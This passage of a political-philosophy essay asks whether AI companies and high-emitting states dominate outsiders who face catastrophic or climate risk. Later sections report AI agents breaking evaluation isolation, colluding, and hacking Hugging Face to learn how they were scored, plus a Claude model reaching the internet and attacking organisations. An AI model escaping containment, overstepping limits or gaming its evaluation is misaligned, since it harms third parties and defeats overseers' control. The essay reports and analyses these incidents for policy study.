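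Whether an effect that no one can escape amounts to being ruled also depends on the stakes. In 1969 American astronauts left lasting footprints on the Moon. Nobody can opt out of living under a Moon with footprints on it, but this doesn't mean they are ruled by whoever left them. France in effect argued that the fall-out from its nuclear tests was also too slight to count. If France had been right about the health risk, Australia would still have had its legal complaint about consent, but few people would have called the fall-out foreign rule.

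Johannes Gutenberg is a harder example. He chose to bring printing with movable type to Europe in the fifteenth century, and nobody could reverse it. It changed the life of almost everyone on the continent, sometimes for the worse, since it helped spread the quarrels that led to religious wars. But he did not rule anyone, because most of the effects depended on what millions of other people decided to print and read, and once other printers had copied the technique, he had no more control over it than anyone else.

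A company that loses control of an AI system would resemble Gutenberg in this last way. It has power over the woman in Nairobi only until things go wrong. A government that passes a bad law stays in charge and can repeal it, whereas an irreversible act ends the decider's power. Irreversibility by itself therefore seems to make the decider *less* like a ruler.

But irreversibility affects when people need a say. Unlike a bad choice of government, an extinction can't be corrected later, so the woman in Nairobi needs a hearing that can delay the run. International law already works somewhat like this. The International Court of Justice can issue interim orders to stop either side from irreparably damaging the other's rights before the judges decide the case, and it doesn't first have to find that one country has been ruling the other.

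Exit matters because leaving is a form of control. Someone who can easily leave can end another person's power over her without asking permission. If she can't leave, she loses that protection, and any discretion the other person has over her becomes more serious. On the legal reading, being unable to leave makes her subjection worse but doesn't create it, since the law binds the Luxembourger whether or not she could move. On the power reading, it also helps determine whether she is subject at all, because a power that people can easily escape is rarely decisive over their basic situation. On either reading, being unable to escape a danger doesn't amount to being ruled if nobody has any discretion.

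Suppose that Hume's captain never gives the man an order and only steers. The man can't escape the sea, but the sea doesn't rule him. The captain can take the ship through a dangerous strait to save a day without asking the man, who would like to be asked. A defender of the legal reading will say that the man is a badly treated passenger, while a defender of the power reading will say that he is the captain's subject. They can agree that he can't leave and still disagree about whether the captain rules him.

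### A right to move somewhere safer

Haines (2016), in *Risk, Consent, and Externalities*, argues that people owe something to outsiders they endanger, but does not claim to show that they rule those outsiders. If it is wrong to harm someone without her consent, it is also wrong to expose her to a more than negligible risk, unless there is a good justification. This raises the paralysis problem again, but Haines thinks the *basic structure* of a just society, meaning its main shared institutions, solves it by allowing people to presume each other's consent.

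Haines first proposes that a person hypothetically consents to a practice if she would rationally prefer a world where it applies impartially to everyone over a world without it. By this test, even a drunk driver hypothetically consents to laws against drunk driving. But people with principled objections to a law may not pass this test, so Haines adds a second version. It compares a world with the practice and adequate regulation, compensation and representation to a world with neither the practice nor these protections. A driver whose exhaust fumes harm her neighbours can presume their consent if fair laws limit pollution, victims can get compensation and everyone has a part in making the rules.

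No such institutions connect the Californian company to Kenya. Haines concludes that a risk to foreigners needs more justification than an equal risk to compatriots. On many versions of the all-subjected principle, the woman in Nairobi has no claim to a say because she and the company don't live under the same institutions. Haines instead argues that the lack of shared institutions makes the risk harder to justify.

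Haines borrows Michael Blake's account of hypothetical consent, but Blake holds that only legal coercion needs this sort of justification. Haines replies that private individuals need some justification for putting others at risk, even though they coerce nobody by law. That seems right, and the O'Polkas would agree. Haines also gives a good argument that states' failure to agree on anything better doesn't show that they accept the present situation, because any single state can block a change that needs everyone's agreement.

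His second test is flawed because it changes both the practice and the protections at once. Suppose a company offers a poor village either nothing or a dangerous chemical plant together with a clinic, a compensation fund and a seat on the board. The villagers might rationally accept the plant for the sake of the clinic. It would be odd to conclude that they consent to the danger, when they would much rather have the clinic without the plant. A better test would hold the protections fixed and check whether people would want the practice as well.

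Haines thinks that those who impose risks on outsiders without their consent can remedy this by stopping, by helping to build shared democratic institutions, or by letting the people at risk move in and join the existing institutions. He expects rich countries to do neither of the first two, so he concludes that the people at risk have a right to migrate. Australia, for example, would have to admit Bangladeshis because it helps to cause the climate harm they suffer.

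Migration would take a Bangladeshi away from the flood, and in time it could give her a vote in the country that helped to cause it. If the woman in Nairobi moved to San Francisco, she could gain only the vote. She would be just as likely to die in a worldwide catastrophe, and her sister in Kenya would have gained nothing. If all 7.955 billion outsiders moved to the United States, they would all eventually have a say, but the American electorate would then be a global one.

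A right to migrate can't make up for the risk when there is nowhere safer to go, so either the company has to stop or somebody has to build the institutions. Haines assumes that states have no general duty to create global institutions, but he allows that particular circumstances could give rise to such a duty. A serious risk that nobody can escape is plausibly one of those circumstances. The institutions would have to rely on regulation and representation, because compensation, like a lawsuit, would come too late.

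### Two per cent at a time

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening bridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, but the driver at least asks. Häggström wrote this the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. He thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might be risking the lives of eight billion people by releasing it, and Altman had asked few if any of them.

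Still, Häggström doubts that the kind of consent doctors ask for can be extended to projects like this. A patient can refuse an operation and go home, but a veto for everyone on Earth would mean paralysis. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is a mistake to speak of informed consent when people have no veto. Häggström wants the companies to get *collective* consent by democratic means instead.

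The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of human extinction that someone would accept for the sake of continued AI development their *Faust parameter*. In 2023 he put his own at 2%, because many other things also threaten humanity and AI might help to prevent them.

With 8.3 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 166 million expected deaths, about 159 million of them outside the United States. And Aaronson's figure is for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because the risks add up. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction after *n* releases is

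1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the cumulative risk is 18% after ten releases, passes one half at the 35th (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51), and reaches 87% after a hundred. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The total risk depends heavily on whether the risk from each release is independent of the others. If there is a 2% chance that the whole approach to building AI would prove deadly at the first release, and a 98% chance that it is harmless, the total stays at 2% no matter how many models follow. The risks are probably partly independent, because the companies use similar methods but each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't. A record of safe releases is somewhat reassuring, though less so if the next model is much more capable than the last.

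Even a correct total would not settle who gets to accept it. Aaronson's 2% is a judgement about how much danger the benefits are worth, and another person might choose zero or 10%. Someone who accepts his figure can still object if a company applies it to her without asking, just as a passenger who would have agreed to jump the bridge can object to a driver who jumps it without asking.

Häggström thinks that democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood it well. But each country holds its own elections. If Americans voted in such an election to accept a 2% risk, they would have consented only for themselves, and the risk would also fall on 23 people in other countries for every American.

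## High-emitting states and the countries most exposed to climate harm

Voters in large countries already help decide how much climate risk everyone else faces when they choose a government's energy policy. The people who stand to lose most from the resulting emissions often live in countries that emit very little, and they have no vote on that policy. If high-emitting states dominate these countries, then one country can have power over another through the side effects of ordinary business, without orders, threats or laws. That would be a useful precedent for the case of the woman in Nairobi.

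### Sixty Vanuatus a year

Global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 55 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). This figure converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. China emitted 29.5% of the total, the United States 11.1%, India 8.3%, the European Union 5.8%, Russia 4.8% and Indonesia 2.5%. Small island developing states, a group of several dozen countries, together emit less than 1%. AOSIS, the alliance that negotiates for them, describes their emissions as negligible.

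Vanuatu, a Pacific republic of about 330,000 people, has led the legal campaign by the countries most exposed to climate harm. If its people emitted greenhouse gases at the world average of about 6.5 tonnes each, Vanuatu would produce 2.1 million tonnes a year, or 0.004% of global emissions. US emissions rose by about 60 times that amount in 2025, an increase of 131.5 million tonnes. Shutting down Vanuatu's whole economy would therefore make no noticeable difference to its climate.

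In 2015 Cyclone Pam caused damage in Vanuatu equal to about 64% of the country's annual output. A storm that did proportionate damage to the United States would cost nearly $20 trillion. Nobody can show that warming caused Pam, but warmer seas give cyclones more energy, and higher seas carry storm surges further inland. Even if countries keep their climate pledges, the UN Environment Programme expects 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming by 2100.

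### The case for domination

Republican theorists usually discuss masters and slaves or employers and workers, but states can dominate each other too. In *Domination and Global Political Justice* (2015), Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore say that states, global institutions and corporations can dominate peoples and other states. Pettit, who has a chapter in their collection, thinks that a people can lose its freedom if a foreign state has unchecked power over its government.

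A high-emitting state can make life in Vanuatu worse by licensing coal mines or subsidising petrol, without needing permission from anyone there. Vanuatu can't do anything comparable in return and can't move out of range, so on this argument it has to rely on the emitters' goodwill.

The climate treaties do little to change this. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions. A committee oversees compliance, but it can't settle disputes or order remedies. A separate fund helps countries that suffer climate damage, but its donors contribute as a form of support and accept no liability. The United States has left the Paris Agreement.

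American officials have come close to asserting the first step of the republican argument, that a high-emitting state decides alone. In May 2026 the US representative told the UN General Assembly that a broad legal duty to prevent climate harm would "impermissibly interfere" with each state's right to manage its own energy policy, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*.

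Unlike the woman in Nairobi, exposed states also have reason to defer to richer ones. Tuvalu, a country of low coral islands with about 10,000 people, signed a treaty with Australia in 2023. Australia, one of the world's largest coal exporters, agreed to let up to 280 Tuvaluans a year settle there. In return, Tuvalu agreed not to make security arrangements with any other country without Australia's consent. Tuvalu may have made a good bargain, but it gave up some control over its foreign policy partly because its land may become uninhabitable.

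Some of the best-known philosophical work on climate and domination is about future generations rather than the countries most exposed today. John Nolt argued in 2011 that people alive today dominate posterity through their emissions, and Patrick Taylor Smith made a similar case in 2013. People who aren't born yet can't bargain, protest or sue, so the imbalance of power is complete. Vanuatu can do all three, so whether anyone dominates it depends on how well those methods work. The victims also differ, because future generations include the descendants of people in high-emitting states.

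An Indonesian study, *Dominasi Emisi Amerika Serikat dan Tiongkok sebagai Harmful Institutions*, does make a complaint on behalf of states. It argues that the United States and China, which produce over 40% of annual emissions, create global structures that disadvantage countries such as the Maldives and Bangladesh. But it takes its theory from Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who accuses rich countries of imposing harmful institutions on the poor, and the "dominance" in its title refers to the two countries' share of emissions, which does not by itself make them rulers of other countries.

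### Ten landowners and a river

People can exercise dominating power recklessly as well as on purpose, so the most obvious objection, that nobody burns coal in order to flood Vanuatu, doesn't help high-emitting states much, even though it is true. Their governments have had decades of scientific reports on what their emissions do.

The objection that no single emitter controls the outcome is harder to answer. At the current rate of about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the world will emit a trillion tonnes in 25 years, which should warm it by about 0.45°C. If countries' shares of emissions stay at the 2024 levels given in The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026), China would cause about 0.14°C of this warming and the United States about 0.06°C. Neither country could cause or prevent the full 0.45°C alone.

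One reply is that small shares add up. Countries that each emit less than 2% of the world's carbon dioxide together emit 32.8% of it, slightly more than China. If every small emitter were right to ignore its own share, no country would be responsible for about a third of the world's emissions. *'We're only 1% of emissions'*, from the British think tank ECIU, found press articles making some version of that excuse in countries that together produce a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide.

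This reply works for blame, but it doesn't establish domination. Suppose ten landowners draw water from a river above a village. The village would still have enough water if any one of them alone took as much as he liked, but not if all ten did. Each may owe the village something, but none has it at his mercy. The ten together are not a master either, at least on Pettit's view, because landowners who never coordinate are not an agent.

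One could say that each landowner dominates the village a little, since China's 0.14°C is more than nothing. Or the village might suffer from *structural domination*, which arises from a system of roles, rules and incentives and needs no single master. Buckinx and colleagues seem to lean this way, since they mention climate change when they discuss domination through structural conditions.

A country's share of emissions is also a poor measure of how much choice it has over them. India emits about 3 tonnes per person and the United States about 17. In 1993 the philosopher Henry Shue distinguished *subsistence emissions*, which people need for a minimally decent life, from *luxury emissions*. An Indian government that brings electricity to poor villages has much less real choice about its emissions than an American government that loosens fuel standards for large cars. If domination requires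 power that a state can freely choose whether to use, the charge of domination applies mainly to emissions that a country could avoid without severe hardship.

### The wrong price

A defender of the emitters can also deny that they exercise power over Vanuatu at all. When a company sells electricity from a coal plant to a household, both sides gain, and the damage to Vanuatu is a by-product of the sale. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders to a transaction an *externality*. Condon's *Is Climate Change an Externality?* traces the idea to the economist Pigou, who observed in 1920 that market prices leave out such costs and argued that a tax equal to the cost would correct them. On this view, the price of electricity is too low, but the emitters do not rule Vanuatu by selling it.

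The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni discusses domination and externalities together in a chapter of Cordelli and Lane's collection *Climate change* (2026). In the LPE Project's *In the Shadow of Commodification*, she describes being bewildered that economists presented climate change as a fairly minor technical error while politicians called it an existential threat.

Correct carbon prices would also leave decisions about the harm to the country that emits. If the United States taxed every tonne of carbon at exactly the cost of the harm it causes, emissions would fall and Vanuatu would be safer. But the US Treasury would keep the money, and American officials would have decided what a flooded village in Vanuatu is worth. Even if they sent the money to Vanuatu, they would still have decided how much flooding to pay for.

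The economist Ronald Coase showed that if bargaining cost nothing, polluters and their victims would reach an efficient outcome no matter who held the legal rights at the start. If the emitters held the rights, Vanuatu would have to pay China and the United States to stop emitting. If Vanuatu held them, China and the United States would have to pay for its permission to emit. The two outcomes might be equally efficient, but Vanuatu could refuse permission only if it held the rights. Republicans care most about that difference, and a theory that considers only efficiency leaves it out.

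The objection holds for ordinary buyers and sellers. A family that switches on a lamp has no noticeable power over Vanuatu. Governments have far more power over it, because they license mines, subsidise fuel and decide which power stations to allow. If anyone dominates Vanuatu through trade, it is more plausibly the states that shape the trade than the people who take part in it.

### A place to stand

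Immanuel Kant offers another way to describe the wrong, one that applies most directly to people driven from their homes by climate change. He argued in the 1790s that everyone has an original right to be wherever nature or chance has placed them, since people have bodies and have to be somewhere. He also held that a country may turn a stranger away only if doing so doesn't destroy him. He defined freedom as independence from being constrained by another person's choice.

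On a Kantian account of climate displacement, a Tuvaluan whose island becomes uninhabitable loses not only her house and garden but also the one place where she could live without asking anyone's permission. Other people's choices cause this loss. Money can buy her another house, but she can live in it only if another country admits her.

This account explains why compensation seems inadequate, and it doesn't require anyone to have wanted her to leave. However, it has trouble explaining what is lost under the Australian treaty. A Tuvaluan who settles in Australia under the treaty has a legal right to be there and can eventually become a citizen, so she has a secure place to live. But Australia can't give her Tuvalu, a country whose people govern themselves on their own land. An objection to that loss has to rest on a right of peoples as well as an individual's right to be somewhere.

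Kant also thought that people who can't avoid affecting one another must enter a shared legal order, so that none of them is judge in his own case. That would give Tuvalu a claim to common rules and a common judge, not a vote in Australian or American elections. For relations between states, though, Kant settled for a voluntary league. His right of refuge would be useless in a worldwide AI catastrophe, since no country would be safe, but the argument for a common judge would be stronger.

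### From a classroom to The Hague

In 2019 a group of law students on a Pacific island began a campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, and Vanuatu's government took up the idea (Northeastern University School of Law, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). On 29 March 2023 the General Assembly asked the court what states must do to protect the climate and what legal consequences follow if they fail and cause significant harm. The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 (full text in United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The opinion is the court's most authoritative statement of the law on the subject, though it is not binding.

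The court found that states have duties under the climate treaties, the law of the sea and human rights law. It also found a duty in *customary law*, the unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding. Every state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities under its control from causing significant harm to the climate. This duty doesn't depend on membership of any treaty, which IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) calls significant given the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

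States must act with *due diligence*, the care reasonably expected of a state with their resources, but they don't have to guarantee success. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. The duty applies whenever there is a risk of significant harm, even before any damage occurs. It includes regulating private companies, as well as procedural duties such as notifying and consulting other states. States must also seek out the relevant science as far as they are able. This requirement would remove the advantage of ignorance that Pettit's account of domination seems to allow.

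The court rejected some states' argument that climate change has too many causes for the law of responsibility to work. It accepted that the risk comes from the sum of everyone's emissions, but held that scientists can work out each state's contribution, and that an injured state can bring a claim against one wrongdoer without suing the others. In the river example, the village could sue a single landowner, and no one would have to show that he ruled the village, because a person can be responsible for part of a harm without having decisive power over its victims.

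The court also held that the Paris Agreement does not give states "unfettered discretion" over their climate targets, which must reflect their highest possible ambition. Republican theorists object to this kind of discretion. If Lovett is right that reliable, publicly known rules reduce domination, the court's opinion helps Vanuatu to the extent that states follow it.

Vanuatu has legal claims but no vote on other states' energy policy. If a state breaches its duties, Vanuatu can demand that it stop, and possibly that it pay. To be paid, Vanuatu would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and its own losses. After a cyclone, for instance, it would have to show how much of the damage climate change caused, and how much of that was due to the state it was suing. Even an uninjured state can demand an end to the breach, because the court held that states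 owe these duties to the whole international community.

Vanuatu's chances of getting a judge to hear such a claim depend on which state it sues. A state can limit the court's power to judge it, as Australia found when it sued France over nuclear tests. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China doesn't accept it either. Vanuatu therefore can't sue the two largest emitters there unless they agree or a particular treaty gives the court jurisdiction. Contestation requires an *effective* way to challenge a decision, and Vanuatu mostly lacks one against these two states, even though it has a good argument.

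### One vote that bound nobody

In February 2026 Vanuatu introduced a draft UN resolution that followed up the opinion and demanded full compensation, as PINA reported in *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). When the General Assembly voted on 20 May, Vanuatu's representative stressed that the text did not assign responsibility to any state. The Assembly adopted it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it. China voted in favour, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*.

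The resolution calls on states to comply with the duties the court identified, and asks the UN secretary-general to report on ways to advance compliance. The report is due for the session that opens in September 2027. Saudi Arabia objected that only the climate treaties should define what states must do. The United States objected that the resolution treated a non-binding opinion as if it settled the law.

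Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so Vanuatu's vote counted as much as the United States'. This is perhaps the closest Vanuatu has come to voting on other countries' emissions, but the resolution isn't binding either.

Small states now use the opinion as a bargaining tool. They cited the court in AOSIS's September statement, *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), to support the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C warming limit. In November, Vanuatu insisted that the opinion guide that year's UN climate conference, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026). Citing the world's highest court gives small states more leverage in negotiations than appealing to kindness, even if nobody can enforce the opinion.

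### What changes with AI

The charge of domination is weaker against AI developers than against high emitters in one important respect, because the harm is less certain. Climate change is already doing damage, and scientists can estimate how much more each extra tonne of emissions will do. Experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and if the chance is tiny, the company's power over the woman in Nairobi is slight. But climate harm mostly builds up over decades, which gives Vanuatu some time to strengthen buildings or move villages, while a sudden AI catastrophe might give Kenya no time to prepare.

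The number of contributors makes the charge against AI developers stronger. Suppose five companies each carry out one training run with an independent one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

Each of the five companies contributes about a fifth of this risk, as a large emitter contributes part of the warming. But any one of them could cause the whole catastrophe, whereas the United States can't cause the whole 0.45°C. Each company is more like a landowner who keeps a weak dam above the village than one who draws some of the water. If one owner repairs his dam, the village is still at risk from four others, any of which could drown it alone.

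Control is also more practical when there are few contributors. A tribunal could hold a hearing for each of a few dozen training runs, but not for each of the billions of people who burn fuel. The paralysis problem is therefore a weaker excuse for AI companies than for emitters.

Intention makes less difference, since neither the emitters nor the AI companies want the catastrophe. But a power company has no use for carbon dioxide and could sell the same electricity without it. Renewable energy is the cheapest kind, as the secretary-general noted in UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026). The danger of AI is harder to separate from the product, because the abilities that could let a system outwit its operators or help design a pathogen also make it valuable. AI companies are trying to create something powerful, which slightly strengthens the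 charge that the people exposed to the risk are being ruled, but this is still very different from seeking power over Kenyans.

The court noted that, in general, all states both contribute to emissions and suffer from them. This makes the climate a little like road traffic, where most people at risk from drivers also drive. The point matters for India and China, but hardly at all for Vanuatu, which produces 0.004% of emissions.

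The woman in Nairobi adds nothing to the risk from the training run. Some of her neighbours may have helped build earlier models, since workers in Nairobi labelled text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, but they had no say in how the company used their work. A high-emitting state can at least tell Vanuatu that every country contributes to climate risk, but the Californian company has no similar reply to someone who has never used its products and imposes no comparable risk on anyone in California.

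## AI companies as private governments over people outside them

Unlike a high-emitting state, the company in California is a business. But philosophers and lawyers have argued for years that firms govern their workers, and more recently that technology firms govern their users. If these arguments also cover people who neither work for a firm nor use its products, the company may govern the woman in Nairobi, who has never heard of it.

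### Bosses, workers and users

Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) makes the best-known case that employers govern workers privately. (She is not the Anderson who sorted theories of coercion.) For Anderson, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders, backed by sanctions, in some area of life. Both states and employers fit this definition. Employers can tell workers what to wear and when to eat, and in much of the United States they can fire workers for what they post online outside work. A government is *private* with respect to a person if she has no say in how it works and no standing to demand that those in charge consider her interests.

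Anderson argues that an employer can be a dictator even though workers can quit, just as Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She counts exit as one of four protections against those who govern, along with the rule of law, guaranteed rights and a voice in decisions, and she thinks most workers need more than exit.

Half of this definition fits the woman in Nairobi. She has no say in what the company does and no standing to demand anything of it, so if it governs her, its government is private. But the company gives her no orders and can't fire her.

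Users are an intermediate case. Facebook tells them what they may post and bans people who keep breaking its rules, and in 2018 the legal scholar Kate Klonick called such platforms the "new governors" of online speech. Facebook also used to let users vote on its policies. In 2012 it asked them whether to end these votes, and promised to follow the result only if 30% of its billion users took part. Nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep the votes, but only about 670,000 people voted, so Facebook abolished them.

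Frank Pasquale, another legal scholar, calls this kind of power *functional sovereignty*. Unlike a state, which rules a territory, Amazon rules a function, such as settling disputes between the buyers and sellers on its site. Technology firms have also used their power against states. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week during a quarrel over a proposed law, and also took down the pages of some health departments and emergency services.

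*Digital Domination* finds a milder form of power in advertising. A man secretly shopping for an engagement ring switches to private browsing so that advertisements don't reveal his plan to his partner. Nobody told him to, but he adapts to what the algorithms might do, somewhat as a slave adapts to a master's moods. It also argues that technology executives can dominate whole political communities, because they can influence elections in countries that have no good way to hold them to account.

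That would include people without an account. A Kenyan who has never used Facebook still lives under the government that Facebook users help to elect. Facebook can also endanger people who don't use it. In 2021 gunmen in Ethiopia murdered Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, after people attacked him in Facebook posts. His son sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Nairobi over its part in spreading the posts, a complaint that would be just as strong if Amare had never used the site. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

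But in both examples the company exercises its power through its users' actions, much as the Federal Reserve exercises power over Kenyans through investors and banks. To reach the woman in Nairobi directly, a company would need some power that doesn't depend on anyone voting or using force.

### Rules built into a model

AI companies also govern users by training models to refuse some requests. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask who should choose the norms a model follows, such as experts in ethics or the people affected. Since reasonable people disagree deeply about values, experts can't justify imposing theirs just by claiming to be right. A democratic procedure might justify the choice of norms.

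Steingrüber and Baum consider two complaints you could make if your AI assistant refused to buy meat because its makers disapprove. The first is that somebody is claiming *authority* over you, which fits only if the system gives you commands or makes claims on you. The second is that somebody is *coercing* you, which requires only that the system restrict what you can do. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed restricts its passenger without giving any commands. If this is coercion, the coercer is whoever chose the norms, and the machine is only the means.

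Whether it is coercion depends on the alternatives. If you can easily buy the meat yourself or switch to another assistant, nobody has coerced you, any more than a supermarket coerces its customers by selling only vegan food. It becomes coercion if one assistant is the standard way to shop and avoiding that assistant is very hard.

This is a looser idea of coercion than Abizadeh's, since the assistant neither threatens anyone nor uses force. Steingrüber and Baum support it by comparing the assistant to a bank account, which an abusive partner can restrict to coerce its owner. But the money in the account belongs to its owner, while the assistant belongs to the company, so the comparison works only once people need the assistant about as much as they need their own money.

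A model's norms can also restrict someone who never uses it. Suppose every bank in Nairobi screens loan applications with the same model, which a Californian company has trained to reject street traders. A street trader then can't borrow from any bank in the city. The company comes close to governing her, though Kenya's parliament could still forbid the banks to use the model.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest that one way to prevent coercion is to keep several AIs with different norms available. That helps users but may hurt outsiders. If five companies train powerful models, a user who dislikes one model's norms can try four others, but a woman in Nairobi who uses none of them is exposed to the risk of a catastrophe from any of the five.

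They also worry that everyone affected could agree only on a minimal set of norms, too few to regulate an AI effectively. This is a smaller problem for catastrophic risk, because even the most minimal set would probably include a rule against helping anyone start a pandemic. Someone must still set the rules of the democratic procedure, and some people could reasonably reject those too, which leads to the same regress as in the vote on who may vote.

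### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an evaluation of its AI agents' hacking skills, in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored. Agents joined in even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

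The Hugging Face hack began on 11 July. OpenAI announced it on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In August the company acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a similar incident, in which its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

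This attack did not require a user. It would still be strange to say that OpenAI governed Hugging Face that weekend. If a farmer's bull breaks through a fence and tramples the neighbour's garden, the farmer owes the neighbour for the damage but hasn't ruled her. OpenAI did not want the attack and had lost control of the agents that carried it out.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, philosophers discussed in *Digital Domination*, argue that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. If they are right, the agents could not have been the rulers, and any complaint about domination has to be made against the company. Even if they are wrong, the complaint still applies to OpenAI, because it had decided whether to run the evaluation, how to contain the agents and how closely to watch them. Hugging Face's safety depended on those decisions before 11 July. The safety of any developer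 in Nairobi who kept her work on Hugging Face's servers also depended on them, to a lesser extent.

### Who could make OpenAI answer

The METR investigators could work only with OpenAI's permission. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and the scope excluded its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. It could also remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the arrangement. Still, OpenAI gave generous access, inviting the researchers back twice to fill gaps and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR states that, with marked exceptions, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions.

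METR needs good relations with AI companies, and it knew its report might discourage them from allowing outside investigations in future. It says this influenced some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. Maheshwari and Nyholm expect people at risk to try to please those who endanger them, and here an investigator had a reason to please the company it was investigating. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and thinks these investigations could take weeks or months.

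California can challenge OpenAI's practices without the company's invitation. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that its practices endanger the public and are therefore a public nuisance under state law. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its new safeguards and published reports, Boone writes.

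Even a state with subpoena power may struggle to find out what happened. California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Smalley (2026) reports these allegations in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, and no court has ruled on them.

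The European Union has moved more slowly. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc reports that the Commission has so far only asked for information, including whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. The AI Act's exemption for research may protect the companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies here, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

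Suppose the agents had broken into a hospital's computers in Nairobi. Kenya has a law against hacking, but the evidence and everyone who ran the evaluation would be in California. The hospital could sue there, since American courts hear claims from foreigners who have suffered damage. The woman in Nairobi, who has only been exposed to a risk, would have no damage to show. She could ask METR to investigate, but METR can only investigate companies that give it access.

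A Kenyan may have to hope that a foreign regulator protects her by accident. If a San Francisco judge makes OpenAI contain its agents better, Kenyans will be safer too. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the case on behalf of Californians, and he can settle it on terms that suit them.

### A secret about the world's encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed a different kind of power on 5 December, when they jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

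The companies had first told the US government, and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the leading AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, publicly urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to the new standards faster.

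Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He wouldn't name the algorithms, and said it was "for NSA" to say who had found the weaknesses and why the details were secret, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

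Everyone else had to piece the story together from warnings that seemed to conflict. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged.

Like most adults in Kenya, the woman in Nairobi probably keeps some money on her phone. She can't look up whether the affected algorithms protect it. The companies decided whom to tell, the NSA decided which allies to tell, and the British agency decided how much to confirm. Kenya doesn't belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States. If nobody has told Kenya's government privately, it knows as little as she does, while an agency that breaks foreign codes knows about a weakness that Kenya's codes may have.

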